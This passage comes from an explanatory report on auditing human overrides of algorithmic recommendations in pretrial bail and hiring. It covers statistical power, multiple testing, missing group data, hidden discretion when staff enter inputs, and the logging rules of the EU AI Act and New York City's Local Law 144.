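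A follow-up study, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and others, 2025), used this logic and found that showing the judge the tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. The tool alone generally did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendations, and it tended to recommend unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

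The Dane County study and the study of 62 judges made different comparisons, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In Dane County, the researchers evaluated the PSA's recommendations as written, including their strictness. Angelova and colleagues, who studied the 62 judges, adjusted the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. A tool may rank defendants better than most judges do and still recommend cash bail too often. The courts, tools and judges also differed, so neither result is a sound basis for predicting what overrides would do in a third city.

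## What an audit can miss in practice

An audit can fail even when the auditor chooses the right test, because there may be too few cases to detect a real gap or the log may omit the step where staff used their discretion.

### How many cases a test needs

Auditors usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. They also want a good chance of finding a gap that does exist. This chance is the test's *power*, and researchers often aim for 80%. If the override rates in two groups are *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, the number of cases needed in each group is about

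*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>) + *p*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>)²

where 7.85 comes from the 5% and 80% targets. Only eligible cases count, so a test of harsh overrides uses only people with a release recommendation.

| Override rates in the two groups | Cases needed per group | Chance of finding the gap with 290 per group |
|---|---|---|
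| 12% and 10% | 3,800 | 12% |
| 14% and 10% | 1,000 | 32% |
| 18% and 10% | 290 | 80% |
| 56% and 54% | 9,700 | 8% |

The rate in the last row is close to the 54% rate of lenient overrides in the mid-Atlantic city. Rates near 50% vary more by chance, so a two-point gap takes more cases to find. The tool there recommended detention for only 16% of defendants, so getting 9,700 detention recommendations per group would require about 60,000 defendants per group. The whole study had about 38,000 cases.

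A finding of "no significant gap" for a single reviewer is weak evidence that no gap exists. If a reviewer has 290 cases in each group and overrides exactly 11% in both, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 5-point gap against one group to a 5-point gap against the other. Extra cases from a large group help only up to a point. Even with unlimited cases from a group with a 10% override rate, an auditor would need about 2,100 cases from a group with a 12% rate to detect the difference.

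### Many reviewers, many false alarms

The mid-Atlantic study had 62 judges. If an auditor separately tests that many unbiased reviewers at the 5% level, about three will fail by chance, and the probability that at least one fails is 96%.

Now suppose six of the 62 reviewers have harsh override rates of 18% for group A and 10% for group B, and each reviewer has 290 eligible cases per group. The auditor can expect to flag about five of these six, along with about three of the 56 unbiased reviewers. More than a third of the flagged reviewers would be unbiased, and the auditor could not tell from the results which ones they were.

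The auditor can demand stronger evidence before failing a reviewer. The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a reviewer fails only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 0.08% of the time. This removes nearly all the false alarms, but the auditor would then find fewer than two of the six biased reviewers. Tang and colleagues use a milder correction that misses fewer biased reviewers. Their guarantee covers groups that don't overlap, which suits reviewers with separate caseloads. Their certification test is one-sided, so an auditor who checks for harshness towards A needs a second test to find harshness towards B.

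Pooling the cases of all 62 reviewers gives about 18,000 per group, enough to find a gap of one point, but it can hide differences between reviewers. The six biased reviewers would produce a pooled gap of only 0.8 points, although the gap is 8 points for the people whose cases they review. If half of the reviewers were harsher on A and the other half were harsher on B by the same amount, the pooled gap would be zero.

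Pooling across years has a similar drawback. Galdón-Clavell argues that any single audit is a snapshot, because the gender gap in Barcelona's shortlists changed so much in five years, and recommends continuous monitoring. That would catch changes sooner, but each month's figures would be based on fewer cases, and repeated tests would produce more false alarms.

*Shrinkage* is a compromise between pooling and separate tests. It moves each reviewer's estimated gap towards the average of all reviewers, and moves it further when the estimate is noisy. The share of a reviewer's distance from the average that remains is

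variation in true gaps / (variation in true gaps + variation due to chance)

where variation means the square of the standard deviation. Suppose reviewers' true gaps average 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2. A reviewer with 290 cases per group and an override rate near 10% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the share is 4/(4 + 6.2), or 39%. An observed gap of 8 points shrinks to 3.7. With 3,000 cases per group, it would shrink only to 7.1.

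Shrunken estimates are more accurate on average and produce fewer false accusations. But they make a biased reviewer with a small caseload look ordinary, which harms the people whose cases go to that reviewer. If most reviewers are biased, shrinkage also pulls a fair reviewer's estimate towards the biased average.

### People whose group is unknown

Missing group data can reverse the apparent gap in override rates. Suppose the algorithm recommends release for 1,000 people in each group, and reviewers detain 140 from A (14%) and 100 from B (10%). If the log is missing the group of half the people detained from A but is otherwise complete, the auditor will calculate an override rate of 7.5% for A (70 of 930) and 10% for B.

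In Barcelona, 14.5% of the records, about 72,000, lacked the candidate's country of origin. Among the rest, analysts shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, 5.8% of those from other EU countries and 6.5% of those from outside the EU. The audit lists only 242 non-EU records, but it also reports that 0.077% of non-EU candidates reached an employer. One person out of 242 would be 0.41%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. If the 242 is right, the records without an origin outnumber the non-EU records by about 300 to 1 and could easily change the result.

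When auditors guess which group each person belongs to, as bank regulators have sometimes done, a real gap usually looks smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have override rates of 14% and 10%, and the auditor guesses correctly for 80% of each group. Each guessed group then includes some people from the other, so the rates appear to be 13.2% and 10.8%. The measured gap is 2.4 points instead of 4, and the auditor needs almost three times as many cases to detect it. This assumes that the guessing errors are unrelated to the override decisions. If the auditor guesses from addresses and reviewers also respond to addresses, the estimated gap could be too large or too small.

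### Stated reasons and unread files

A list of reasons to choose from makes overrides easy to count but can hide why reviewers made them. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Pretrial officers there interview defendants, calculate the risk score and send the judge a report, which may recommend something different from the tool. Some officers recommended detention for people addicted to drugs because they thought jail was safer for them than home. One officer distrusted a low score for someone charged with arson because it was the person's first arrest, so there was no history to judge by. Another did not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offences because of how it would look.

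All three officers could have picked "public safety" from a menu of override reasons. The first was trying to protect the defendant, the second was unsure about the score, and the third feared criticism. An auditor would want to treat these overrides differently, especially if one group faces more of the charges that attract criticism.

Logs are even less informative when the reviewer follows the recommendation, because the entry looks the same whether the reviewer read the file or just clicked "accept". Suppose reviewers override 20% of the files they read in both group A and group B, but read 60% of A's files and 30% of B's. The log will show override rates of 12% and 6%. The reviewers judge both groups' files by the same standard but read A's more often, so training them to judge more fairly would not close the gap.

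Reviewers sometimes agree with the tool on principle and sometimes ignore it. One officer Riley interviewed believed that nobody should override an assessment. *The Intuitive-Override Model*, by DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, cites research in which probation officers completed the required assessments but rarely used the scores to manage cases. If an officer who ignored the score happened to choose what it recommended, the log would still record agreement.

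### Discretion before the score exists

A decision log usually starts with the score, but staff can use discretion earlier, when they enter the facts. The inputs to Virginia's pretrial tool include whether the defendant has a job or a history of drug abuse. Riley found two officers in the same agency with different definitions of employment. One required 20 hours of work a week and didn't care whether the defendant paid tax on the income. The other required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. The state's manual mentions past treatment for drug abuse but doesn't specify how far back to look. To assess drug abuse, one officer relied on convictions, counselling and failed drug tests, while an officer elsewhere relied on what defendants told her.

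Some officers also changed inputs deliberately. When a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, one officer would "play with it and change it to see where it falls". If the recommendation changed, the officer sometimes kept the new answer and sometimes didn't. The officer said this seldom made a difference.

Suppose 100 people in each of groups A and B score one point above the cut-off for a detention recommendation. Officers count informal work as a job for 10 people in A and 30 in B, which lowers their scores enough for a release recommendation. If the judge then follows every recommendation, 90 people from A and 70 from B go to jail. The log contains no overrides, and people with the same recorded score receive the same decision, so any test that takes the recorded score as given would miss the 20-percentage-point gap in detention rates.

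An auditor can check, separately for each group, whether unusually many people score just below the cut-off and too few just above it. This might reveal deliberate changes but would not reveal officers who define a job differently, since their choices affect scores everywhere on the scale. To detect those differences, the auditor would have to compare officers who see similar people.

An audit of overrides leaves out defendants who have no score, because they have no recommendation to override. In Virginia, officers can't calculate a score without an interview in jail. Pretrial officers suspected that some jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. A public defender said a note that a defendant had failed to cooperate counted against the defendant in court.

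Limits on overrides can lead officers to use their discretion in less visible ways. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers shouldn't override more than 15% of recommendations. An officer who wants to stay under the limit can leave the recommendation alone and write a note to the judge about "aggravating" circumstances instead. One officer who frequently overrode recommendations said that the state had asked about it but never imposed a penalty. In places with no formal override, staff used other methods, such as attaching a written narrative to the file.

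Riley treats all of these actions as overrides and sorts them by whether a rule governs them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break a rule. A log captures only the formal ones. The interviews can't show how common the others are and don't compare defendants by race, so they show how a hidden disparity could arise but not how large it is. Part of the sample came from places that had won grants to reduce jail populations, where staff may reflect more on these tools than staff elsewhere.

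Centralising the work closes some of these routes. Kentucky calculates scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that needs no interview. But its officers also report on matters such as a defendant's finances and drug use, and these reports can still lead a judge to depart from the recommendation.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, has the most detailed rules on logging and human oversight, but they don't yet apply to the tools most relevant here, the "high-risk" systems listed in its Annex III, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring. Because standards and national regulators were late, the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the date for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. By October 2026, only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025),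 a timeline updated that month.

Many existing tools will have longer to comply, because a system already on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so a company could buy an unchanged 2025 hiring tool in 2029 that would still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

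Article 12 of the 2024 text requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. It describes what the log is for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, but for most systems it doesn't list what the log must contain. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, for which the log must identify the people who checked the results. A company could log overrides as events, but the Act doesn't clearly require it.

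Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse their output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. These rules protect a reviewer's ability to override but don't require anyone to measure whether overrides fall more heavily on one group. The six-month minimum is also too short for many audits. A lender may not know for years whether a borrower will default, and the Allegheny tool predicted outcomes over two years.

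The 2026 amendment makes it easier to check for bias by ethnicity and other sensitive traits. Its new Article 4a lets organisations process data on these traits when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but does not require this of organisations that only use a system. The organisation must not pass the data to others, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. These privacy safeguards could make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the analysis later. The article mainly concerns bias in AI systems, so it is unclear how far an organisation could rely on it to study its own staff.

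### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group by dividing its rate by that of the group with the highest rate.

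Whether the audit includes human decisions depends on the tool. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of the men and half of the women do, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if recruiters then interview 40% of the high-scoring men and 20% of the high-scoring women. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor can count those who move forward after its use, and that count may reflect a recruiter's choices. But the resulting ratio combines the effects of the tool and the recruiter, so a recruiter's bias could cancel out the tool's. The auditor does not have to compare recommendations with final decisions in either case.

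The law also applies only if the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters often override the tool can argue that it does none of these. Employers with the most overrides may therefore be the least likely to be legally required to have an audit.

An audit may use data from several employers if each employer relying on the audit contributes its own records or has never used the tool. Pooling gives the auditor more cases but little information about the recruiters at any one company. The auditor must leave out people of unknown sex or race and report how many were left out, and may drop any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to Ogletree Deakins' *New York City Releases New Guidance*, the city doesn't allow auditors to guess group membership and hasn't set a standard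 for statistical significance.

The rule's own illustration shows why such a standard matters. A tool scores 92 men and 76 women, and 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82, just above the usual 0.80 threshold. The confidence interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in the women's favour to 25 points in the men's. When the illustration combines sex and race, two groups, one of 16 people and one of 4, tie for the highest rate, and every other group is compared with that rate. Groups this small may have the highest rate by chance, which would make the other groups' ratios look worse than they should.

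| Needed to test overrides | EU AI Act | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation stored | Automatic log, with contents mostly unspecified | No specific duty |
| Final human decision | Not listed | Sometimes part of a combined rate |
| Reviewer's identity | Only for remote biometric identification | Not required |
| Person's group | Allowed under strict conditions | Required for the audit, with unknowns left out |
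| In force | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems | Since July 2023 |

Compliance in New York seems low, although nobody knows the exact rate. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. The study's main point is that outsiders can't tell which employers the law covers, although Galdón-Clavell cites it as finding that 5% of "covered" employers had published audits.

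Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. This could mean the tools are fair, but employers with worse results also have a reason not to publish them. The law sets no maximum disparity, but a poor published ratio may be used as evidence in a discrimination claim.

Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 depends on complaints, and applicants rarely know when they have grounds to complain. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement would produce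 more audits, but those audits would still not measure overrides.

### Records that make overrides testable

An organisation that wants to test its overrides has to collect more than either law requires. It should store the recommendation, with a timestamp, before the reviewer decides. If staff later change an input, the log should keep both versions and the name of the person who changed it. An auditor could then see, for example, that an officer recalculated a score three times before the recommendation changed to release. The log should also include people who never received a score, with the reason.

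The organisation should also record who reviewed each case and, where it can, assign cases by rota. A rota is not always practical, because an office may want its most experienced worker on the hardest cases, and a county with one judge has nobody to rotate. An office could keep its specialists on the hardest cases and still assign a random share of ordinary cases by rota.

Follow-up outcomes should come from a source that the reviewer doesn't control, as the hospital records did in the Colorado trial. The agency also has to keep the records long enough. An office with 2,000 release recommendations a year in each group would need almost two years of cases to detect a difference between rates of 12% and 10%, and then more time for the outcomes of the last cases to be recorded.

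An agency could check whether agreement reflects a real review by asking reviewers, in a random sample of cases, to record their own view before they see the recommendation. It could also send some cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the recommendation or the first decision. Both methods take staff time, and a reviewer who has already recorded a view may be less willing to change it.

### Required reasons and supervisor approval

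There is little evidence that requiring reasons or approval makes overrides fairer. Kentucky judges had to give a reason for an override, but two words were enough. Federal probation officers need both a reason and approval for a discretionary override, and their overrides still made the risk levels less accurate. The federal studies have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the overrides would have been worse without these checks.

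Riley's interviews suggest that such rules can also backfire. Virginia officers have to justify a formal override in writing, and some influenced the judge in other ways instead. Cohen and colleagues worried that federal officers might alter scores if they could no longer override them. The Virginia officer who tried out different answers shows that this can happen even where officers can still override. A supervisor who reviews only formal overrides won't see that an input was changed.

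Written reasons can still help an auditor, as they did in the federal studies. An agency could separately test their effect on fairness by requiring them in a randomly chosen half of cases. About 3,800 eligible cases in each half would be enough to detect a fall in the override rate from 12% to 10%. To detect whether the requirement narrows the gap between two groups by two points, the agency would need about 7,700 cases per group with the requirement and as many without it, or roughly 31,000 in all. Few offices have that many, so several would have to run the trial together.
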